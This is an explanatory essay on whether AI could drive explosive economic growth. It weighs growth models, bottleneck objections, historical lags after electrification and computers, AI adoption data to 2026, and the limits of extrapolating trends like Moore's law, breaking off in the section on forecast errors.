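Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no upward trend in the growth rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this lack of acceleration to falling birth rates. Until about 1880, extra output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. After that, families in industrial countries had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output still made people wealthier and better educated but no longer increased the population.

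Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising, which made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady economic growth of the past century. If so, economic growth should slow as population growth does, unless something else does the work that the additional people would have done.

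Davidson thinks AI could cause another jump in growth. If AI systems and robots could do any job that a person can, companies could use their profits to build more workers, just as they now build more machines. Extra output would again lead to more workers and more ideas. He asks whether this could produce "explosive growth", which he defines as world output growing more than 30 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, state the condition for acceleration precisely. Let β measure how strongly output responds to everything that investment can expand. If doubling all of it doubles output, β is 1, and if output rises by less, β is below 1. Let *r* measure how strongly technology responds to extra research, allowing for the fact that ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if

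β + r > 1

Estimates for the United States put *r* at about 0.32. Today investment can expand machines and buildings but not the number of people. Machines and buildings earn about a third of national income, which suggests a β of about 0.33. The sum of *r* and β is then 0.65, too low for growth to accelerate. If investment could also expand the workforce, β would be close to 1 and the sum about 1.3. The same calculation accounts for the steady growth of the past century and predicts acceleration once AI can replace workers.

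Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the AI workforce could grow fast enough even without technological progress. Using 2023 prices and a mid-range estimate of how much computation the brain performs, they calculated that hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output could then grow by more than 30 percent a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assumed, growth would not reach that rate at those prices. The calculation omits the cost of robot bodies.

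*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, by a critic at the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that such results are highly sensitive to returns to investment. If returns are even slightly below constant, growth eventually slows, and if they are slightly above, output accelerates toward infinity. This is a strong objection to the calculation without new technology, which assumes exactly constant returns. It is weaker against the argument that includes research, which allows any β above 0.68.

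### Are the data good enough?

All of this assumes that growth accelerated with the size of the economy before 1880. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports roughly that pattern in De Long's figures, but Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the figures can support it. Many of the early population numbers come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

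Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700 and found plausible values of *b* from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, the value that gives ordinary exponential growth.

Whether growth appears to have sped up during the farming era can depend on a single uncertain number, the estimate of world output in the year 1. Suppose output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before that. In Roodman's data, the whole increase from 10,000 BCE to 1820 was less than 500-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and output only doubled by 1700, the same rate implies about 60-fold growth in the earlier period, which is quite possible, so growth need not have sped up.

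Garfinkel considers it at least as plausible that growth rose in a single transition lasting a few centuries. Economic historians have described several causes that could have worked together. In Robert Allen's account, for instance, expanding trade raised wages in England, and high wages and cheap coal then made it worthwhile to invent labor-saving machines. If causes like these were responsible, the size of the world economy alone is weak evidence of when the next acceleration will come.

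Two tests that do not depend on fitting a curve to the whole series give conflicting results. In the first, Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But it could have a cause other than population, since Eurasia, for example, had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

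The other test counts against a smooth process. Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after accounting for earlier growth. Since 1990 output has been consistently lower than the model predicted.

Roodman accepts that growth may have come in bursts and that they may all be in the past. But he thinks Garfinkel was wrong to test mainly Kremer's claim that growth rises in exact proportion to output (*b* = 1), since any value of *b* above zero would still make growth accelerate. He also objects that a claim such as "growth came in phases" can fit any data unless it specifies how much random variation to expect. His own model specified this, so he could show that it failed to predict the industrial revolution.

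Another jump is still possible if we reject the hyperbolic model, since Hanson's phases also imply one. Holden Karnofsky similarly writes in Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that if industry was a new kind of growth, the question is whether another, faster kind could follow. The poor data do, however, undermine any particular date for a jump, such as 2047.

### The bottleneck objection

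Another objection is that even if AI does most work, the remaining tasks could limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links", because an economy that needs every task can produce only as much as its slowest ones allow.

Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks. The amount done of each task is 1 at first, and total output is

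10 ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

where *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the amounts done of each task. Total output also starts at 1. Machines then take over nine of the tasks, but only people can do the tenth.

| Amount machines do of each of the nine tasks | Total output if the tenth task stays at 1 | Total output if all workers move to the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 92 |
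| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

If machines take over nine of ten tasks and the amount of the tenth that gets done stays the same, output cannot rise more than tenfold, however good the machines become. If the workers who lost the other nine jobs can all do the tenth equally well, ten times as much of it gets done and the limit rises to a hundredfold. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same hundredfold figure to argue that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth. But growth would average at least 30 percent a year only if the hundredfold increase took less than about 18 years, or the tenfold increase less than about nine.

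The limits depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the example it is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter. They calculate that unlimited productivity in all the work software now does, about 2 percent of the US economy, would raise output by no more than about 2 percent. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. But at an elasticity of 0.75, unlimited productivity in cognitive work would more than triple output. These calculations hold the other tasks fixed, so they leave out any gain from workers changing jobs.

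Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold over time, with workers free to move and AI speeding up research. In one simulation, machines improve at the rate they have in US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under the old trend. In the other, machines across the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

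Jones and Tonetti roughly check their faster simulation with the same formula as the hyperbolic model. With a *b* of 1.06 and initial growth of 4.2 percent, the formula has output becoming infinite in about 23 years. In the full simulation this takes nearly 40 years, so weak links slow the explosion but don't stop it. If people must always do a small share of the work, such as calming a patient with dementia or running a kindergarten class, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at that work, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year.

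These figures are less certain than they look. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They found that machines in private business had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. When they halved ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation, this minimum fell to 0.1 points. They describe the paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

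Much of the disagreement is about how soon automation will reach the last tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does. The fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses has growth of 13 percent. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

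The two sides agree more about the order of events. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect the last tasks to be the most valuable, since automating them removes the final bottlenecks. Even if AI took over tasks at a constant pace, growth would be slow at first and very fast near the end. Both sides should therefore expect AI to have a small effect on output in the early years.

Energy, land or regulation could also limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. This leaves room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold even if technology becomes no more efficient. On regulation, they cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s England restricted machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers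 took out both, and it gave up the policy by the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology in one country, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can limit the use of AI at home, for instance by requiring a human doctor or judge.

### What two or three transitions can support

Hanson's range of 9 to 16 days looks precise because the three past speed-ups happened to be of similar size. Even if all speed-ups are random draws from the same distribution, the next one is equally likely to hold any rank in size among the four, so it has only a 50 percent chance of falling between the smallest and largest so far. Without the brain data, which does not measure an economy, there are only two past speed-ups and the chance is one in three.

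Whether another jump will come this century is even less certain, because the answer depends on how one measures the time between jumps. A standard rule for rare events puts the chance of at least one more at

1 − (T ÷ (T + t))^n

where *n* is the number of past events, *T* is the period in which they happened and *t* is the period ahead. There have been two jumps, to farming and to industry, in about two million years. Over the 74 years to 2100, the rule gives a chance of about one in 13,500. But world output has doubled about 24 times in those two million years, and at 3 percent growth it will double about three more times by 2100. Measured in doublings, the chance is 1 − (24 ÷ 27)², or 21 percent.

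Doublings are the better measure if a larger economy produces more inventions, as Kremer's model assumes. But the 21 percent then depends on that theory as well as on the two jumps. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same rule to bottlenecks. They count falling birth rates as the one new bottleneck that appeared while growth rates rose about thirtyfold from their farming-era level. This gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth rates rise tenfold again. After considering specific bottlenecks, they put the actual risk lower.

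The base rate for a jump also depends on which technologies AI is grouped with. Electricity, cars and computers all changed daily life, but growth per person in the richest countries stayed near 2 percent. If AI belongs with them, the base rate is close to zero. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as the right starting point for most new technologies, but they make an exception for AI that can replace workers, because labor is the one major input that companies cannot increase by investing. The case for another jump therefore depends more on whether AI can remove this limit than on the number of past jumps.

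The fact that nobody has ever seen rapid growth is not enough reason to dismiss it. Davidson points out that growth of 0.3 percent a year would have been unprecedented in 1400, as would 3 percent in 1900. Yet the economists in a survey he cites each thought it at least 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not ask about advanced AI.

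Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth about as likely as not if AI automates nearly all work. AI's rapid progress since 2021 is a good reason to raise Davidson's estimate of the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, but much less reason to raise his estimate of the chance that it then causes explosive growth, which depends on bottlenecks that no past transition has tested.

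## How long did earlier inventions take to change the economy?

People who expect AI to change the economy gradually often cite the electric motor. American factories first used motors in the early 1880s, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The motor's invention, its adoption and the gains in productivity came at different times over four decades. If AI follows the same course, even very capable systems could take a long time to affect output.

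### How factories switched to electricity

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) explains that the engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

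Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. At first, manufacturers put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could then shut down one group while the rest kept running, and could arrange departments to suit the work. A few manufacturers gave every machine its own motor, which was called unit drive. Most engineers advised against this for all but the largest machines. Separate motors often needed five to seven times as much total capacity, because each had to handle its machine's maximum load, while a shared motor only had to handle the group's average load.

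Manufacturers who switched to electric drive gained far more from redesigning their factories than from saving energy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of costs. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with cranes and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports that factories switching to electric drive had often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same machines, floor space and number of workers.

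The table combines Devine's figures with estimates of electric power's share from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and David and Wright (2003), *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. In both productivity columns, 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power driving US factory machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
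|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

From 1899 to 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, yet output per hour grew by only 28 percent. In the next ten years, output per hour grew by 72 percent, and output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by half.

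David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them did not pay. Electricity from power companies also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917. When companies invested heavily in new plants during the 1920s, they could design the buildings for unit drive from the start. Some old plants never changed, and a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

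Electricity was one of several causes of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading at the same time. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, which is good evidence that electricity mattered. But the forty-year delay also reflects the war, the labor market and the price of power, so we have no reason to expect another technology to take exactly as long.

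David and Wright report that productivity, measured as output relative to both labor and capital, rose during the 1920s by 76 percent in manufacturing and by 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole. An AI boom of that size would be historic, but it would fall far short of the 30 percent annual growth that some economic models predict.

### Steam, computers and the productivity paradox

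Steam power took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention.

The best-known version of the puzzle, called the productivity paradox, involves computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to David, US output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972. As offices filled with computers, growth fell to 1.3 percent a year from 1972 to 1988 and to 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996.

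Some economists suspected that official statistics were missing the gains, especially in industries such as finance, where output is hard to measure. David found that the growth of these industries could explain only about 12 percent of the slowdown. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David thought both explanations were partly right, but he put more weight on a third, which he had set out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that computers were at the stage electric motors had reached around 1900. Computers provided 0.6 percent of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, 5 percent in 1985 and 14 percent in 1990. It was too early to expect a surge in productivity while these shares were so low and most companies were still organized around paper.

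US productivity growth recovered in the second half of the 1990s, about 25 years after Intel's first microprocessor. This supports David's argument, which he had made since 1989, that the slowdown was probably temporary. But the recovery faded after about a decade, so computers did not permanently restore the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s.

Economists now often call this pattern a productivity J-curve, a term from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Companies that adopt a major technology first spend time and money on training and reorganization. Official statistics count most of this as a cost and little of it as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies the idea to AI and notes that the costs have already arrived. Demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips, which has made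 consumer electronics more expensive.

Selection bias weakens the J-curve as a forecasting tool. Economists study electric motors and computers because these eventually raised productivity, but a technology that never did would look the same in its early years. Weak productivity figures therefore do little to show whether an AI boom is coming.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* applies this history to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society through the same slow stages as other powerful technologies, even if its effects are large, and that people and institutions will have a say at each stage.

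*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates the stages with computer programming. Researchers invent a method, in this case the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters learn to use the product, perhaps to build simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organizations adapt to the new possibilities, perhaps with software tailored to each individual. A better model can speed up the early stages, but adaptation depends on habits, management and law. Factory owners faced a similar limit when they could buy good motors but their buildings were still unsuitable.

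In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They stress that they are not predicting a slowdown in AI research, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough tests their view. The bottlenecks they describe lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the costs of not modernizing it are enormous. In other fields, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, the lawyers become more productive but the court doesn't resolve the case any sooner.

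Critics reply that AI doesn't need new power lines or buildings. It runs on phones and computers that people already own, and developers can give a new model to hundreds of millions of users in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they think it has made adoption only slightly faster, because people still have to change how they work. The history of the electric motor supports their view. Connecting a motor to a factory's old shafts was fairly easy, but most of the gains came only after the factory was redesigned.

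A stronger reply is that AI might do the redesigning itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A sufficiently capable system could learn on the job, adapt to each organization and solve the problems of its own deployment. An electric motor could not plan a factory, but an AI system that can join a company much as a new employee does might not need the company to reorganize at all. Such a system still could not license itself to practise medicine or take legal responsibility for a bridge, so the reply is much weaker for regulated work.

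Another criticism concerns the early stages. *Lab vs. Life* argues that a normal technology improves slowly because developers have to learn from its use in the world. Waymo's self-driving cars fit this description, since each step in their twenty-year development required painstaking road trials. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero does not, since it learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing only against itself. It is still unclear whether most economically valuable work is more like driving or chess. Software and mathematics are closer to chess because a computer can check many of the results, while managing a hospital is closer to driving.

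Narayanan and Kapoor think they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Even then, they expect the outside bottlenecks to remain.

### Has AI spread faster than computers and the internet?

Comparisons of adoption speed depend heavily on the starting dates chosen. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) notes that 25 percent of American workers used computers in 1984, fourteen years after the Intel microprocessor, and concludes that generative AI is spreading much faster. But 1984 was only three years after IBM launched its personal computer. Computer adoption looks slow if it is measured from the microprocessor while generative AI is measured from ChatGPT, a finished product released in November 2022. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017 and would be a fairer match for the microprocessor.

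The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming avoided this problem by counting from each technology's first mass-market product. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they found that nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. Overall, its use had spread faster than that of the personal computer or the internet, but at work it had spread only about as fast as the personal computer. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) cites their finding that the early users of both technologies were very similar in education and occupation.

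Economic effects depend much more on use at work than on overall use. Anthropic, which sells AI to businesses, reports in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) that 40 percent of US employees said they used AI at work, double the share in 2023. It also says that AI reached adoption rates in two years that the internet took around five years to reach. The most striking figures come from groups that are far from typical. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80 percent of students at an elite college had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Computers took more than twenty years to reach 80 percent of working-age Americans, but students at such a college would probably have adopted computers faster than the country as a whole too.

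Figures for companies differ even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports from Census Bureau data that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, taken at almost the same time, which found that 69 percent of businesses used AI. Part of the gap probably comes from company size, because most American firms are tiny and a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Neither figure measures how much of a company's work involves AI.

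Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of user counts. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason step by step, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024. These figures are from the technology's first years, and the number of people using reasoning models jumped when OpenAI began selecting them automatically in August 2025. That jump is some evidence against the gradualist view because it shows that a better product can remove some barriers quickly, although it happened within a single app.

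### Use, jobs and output in 2026

By 2026 many American companies used AI, but few used it for much of their work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and called adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), based mostly on data up to June, Federal Reserve economists found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on employment were small and mixed, with some signs of change among workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

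AI can be common at work and still barely change national output. Suppose 40 percent of employees use it and each saves one hour in a forty-hour week. That saves 1 percent of all working hours. Even if everyone spends the saved time producing more, output rises by only about 1 percent. Spread over three years, that is about a third of a percentage point a year, which would be hard to notice among the ordinary ups and downs of productivity.

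Some economists think the gains from AI are already visible. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average rate over the previous decade, and argued that the economy was moving from investment in AI to a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI infrastructure could account for much of the growth in output. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, had seen no effect in national data, but changed his mind in March 2026 after officials revised the figures upward.

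Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, raise a more serious problem for this reading. Most of the pickup in US productivity growth came before generative AI was widely used, so something else must have started it. AI may have helped to sustain the pickup, but one good year is too little evidence to tell. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

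In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman separated the effect of building AI infrastructure from the effect of using AI. A new data center adds to output while workers are building it, even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. Furman (2026) found that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to US output, so only about 0.3 points could.

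Furman then ran the spending through the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, which also allows for effects such as higher interest rates, and again got about 0.3 percent of GDP. Adding the boom in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raised the total to about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman left out any productivity gains from AI because he considers the signs of them "debatable and not large". If the construction boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, the model predicts that growth would fall by about half a percentage point the following year.

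The 0.6 percent therefore reflects what investors expect from AI and is not evidence that AI has made anyone more productive. Investors also spent heavily on telecom networks in the late 1990s, well before there was enough traffic to fill them.

### Observations that would favour each side

Current figures on adoption and productivity cannot settle the dispute because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes, they "cut both ways". Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) have proposed a better test, which is to monitor whether AI's effects spread from investment to the labor market and to economy-wide productivity.

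Factory productivity surged about 37 years after Edison began selling power, and US productivity recovered about 25 years after the first microprocessor. Similar delays after ChatGPT's release would put a productivity surge from AI between about 2047 and 2059, or five years earlier if counted from the transformer. A broad surge before 2035 would show that these precedents were a poor guide to AI's timing, even if the gains were no larger than those of the 1920s.

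Such a surge would have to reach well beyond companies that make chips or build data centers. In the 1920s, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. If ordinary companies got large gains within months of adopting a new system, without first reorganizing, that would be stronger evidence against the gradualists, because it would suggest that AI was doing the work of adaptation itself. Rapid gains in hospitals or courts would be even stronger evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect rules and institutions to hold AI back there.

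The gradualists would gain support if AI systems became able to do most office work but employees' hours using them and companies' output rose only slowly. Their case would be stronger if companies that had reorganized around AI pulled ahead of those that had merely bought it, as happened with the electric motor. If even the reorganized companies showed no gains after many years, both sides would have overestimated AI.

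## How far ahead can a trend like Moore's law be extended?

Some technological trends last for decades, while others stop soon after people begin to rely on them. The number of components on a computer chip has grown roughly exponentially since about 1960, but processor clock speed, which once rose almost as steadily, has changed little since 2004. Anyone extending a trend in AI faces the same uncertainty, and the record of other technologies gives some idea of how large the errors are likely to be.

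### Moore's extrapolation

Physicists at Bell Labs built the first transistor, an electronic switch with no moving parts, in 1947. In the late 1950s, engineers learned to make several transistors and their connections on a single piece of silicon, called an integrated circuit or chip. Mody (2017) recounts in *Moore's Regula* that Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed in 1965 that the most profitable number of components per chip had doubled about every year since 1959.

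In The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore recalls that the most complex circuit of 1965 had 50 to 60 components, and that he simply extended the line for another ten years. Ten annual doublings take 64 components to about 65,000, the figure he gave for 1975. ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* notes that he later called this "a wild extrapolation", and that it held true.

Another ten years at the same rate would have given 67 million components by 1985. The densest memory chips of the mid-1980s stored about a million bits, each in one transistor and one capacitor, so they had about two million components, some 32 times fewer than the trend implied. Moore had expected the slowdown and, according to Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023), revised the doubling time to two years in 1975. He reasoned that part of the early growth had come from eliminating empty space on the chip, and that little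 of that space remained. Doubling every two years from 65,000 components in 1975 gives 2.1 million in 1985, almost exactly the number those chips had.

Mollick (2006) questions the law's reputation for accuracy. Popular versions put the doubling time at "every year or two", which over 20 years could mean anything from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase. The two-year version has nonetheless done well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion, which works out to one doubling every two years. Part of the increase came from making chips bigger. Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon whose combined area is more than a hundred times that of the 1971 chip. The number of transistors per unit of area doubled about every 2.7 years.

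### What continued and what stopped

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard of IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers cut a transistor's length, width and voltage by 30 percent, it takes up half the area, switches about 40 percent faster and uses half the power. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same space without making the chip hotter.

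Chip designers had made processors faster without overheating them by lowering the voltage, but this stopped working in the mid-2000s, according to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leakage grows as the voltage they need to switch on falls. Designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, so any further increase in speed would have produced too much heat. Intel's processors had gone from 5 million cycles a second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. Another 20 years at that rate would have given more than 600 billion. The fastest desktop processor Intel sold in 2024 reached 6.2 billion, about a hundredth of that.

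In 2004, 26 years of data on clock speed showed little sign of trouble, but engineers could measure the current leaking through transistors. When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. This did little for programs that must work through their steps in order, but it suited neural networks, which can do thousands of multiplications at the same time. AI therefore lost less than most software from the stall.

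### More researchers for the same growth

Component counts kept growing because chip companies spent far more on research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) divides research spending by a skilled worker's wage to find how many researchers the money could pay for. Transistor counts grew steadily by about 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, but maintaining that rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Each researcher's contribution to growth fell by almost 7 percent a year.

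If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level and each one's contribution had still fallen as much as it did, transistor counts would have been growing by only 2 percent a year in 2014, doubling every 36 years. This estimate exaggerates the slowdown, since fewer researchers would have used up the easy ideas more slowly. But it shows why a smooth curve can be misleading. The growth rate stayed constant only because research effort also grew exponentially, and no industry can increase its research staff 18-fold every 43 years forever.

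Walden Rhines, a former chip-design executive, favours a different explanation, described in Bits&Chips. In many industries, companies learn from experience, so costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. If that percentage is 20 and total production doubles every year, costs fall 20 percent a year, which looks just like Moore's law. If production later doubles only every four years, costs fall by about 5 percent a year at the same rate of learning. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that an earlier comparison found this rule and Moore's law about equally good at forecasting. Mody, in *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, calls Moore's law an engine because companies also treated it as a target.

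### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over and improves even faster, which keeps overall growth exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and traces it through five computing technologies since about 1900: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. As Fisher and Severini describe, he extends the pattern to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

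Farmer and Lafond cite long-run studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially, which suggests that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less. Even integrated circuits seem to have advanced in steps. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) describes the density of Intel's chips with S-curves in which density grew at least tenfold over about six years, then barely grew for about three.

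But a successor does not always arrive. Travel became faster through a similar chain, from horses to trains to propeller planes to jets, and then speeds stopped rising. Airliners cruise no faster today than in the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003 without a replacement.

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that Kurzweil's whole chain is the lower part of a larger S-curve, because nothing can grow exponentially forever in a finite world. In 2021 he pointed out that on Kurzweil's trend the previous 20 years should have produced roughly five milestones as important as the transistor or the internet, and he could find none. Such counts are weak evidence for either side. Historians know more about recent centuries and list more events from them, which makes change seem to accelerate, but the importance of the newest inventions is hard to judge so early, which has the opposite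 effect.

Extrapolations of steady exponential growth and of accelerating change have both failed badly. The historian Henry Adams, who expected technological progress to head for infinity, observed that the world's coal output doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate it would have grown nearly 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it grew only about elevenfold. In 1909 Adams also divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would give way to an electric phase of 17 years and then a final phase of 4 years, ending in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the end would come in about 2025. The rule gives different dates depending on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years, so Adams would have got a much earlier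 date by counting in months.

Modis made the opposite mistake when he expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent. A small change in the data can change the estimated ceiling a lot. Suppose three surveys taken at equal intervals find that 20, 35 and 50 percent of people use a technology. The only S-curve that passes through all three points has a ceiling of 70 percent. If the last survey finds 52 percent instead, the ceiling is 83 percent. At 54 percent it is 104 percent, which is impossible.

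### How large are the errors?

Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They ran thousands of hindcasts, each using only the six years of costs up to some past date, and compared them with actual costs up to 20 years later.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year costs change by the average rate plus or minus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. A forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and adds the average change over the past *m* years for each of the next *τ* years. If σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, the forecast goes wrong in two ways:

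- New shocks accumulate. After *τ* years their variance (the average squared error) is σ²*τ*.
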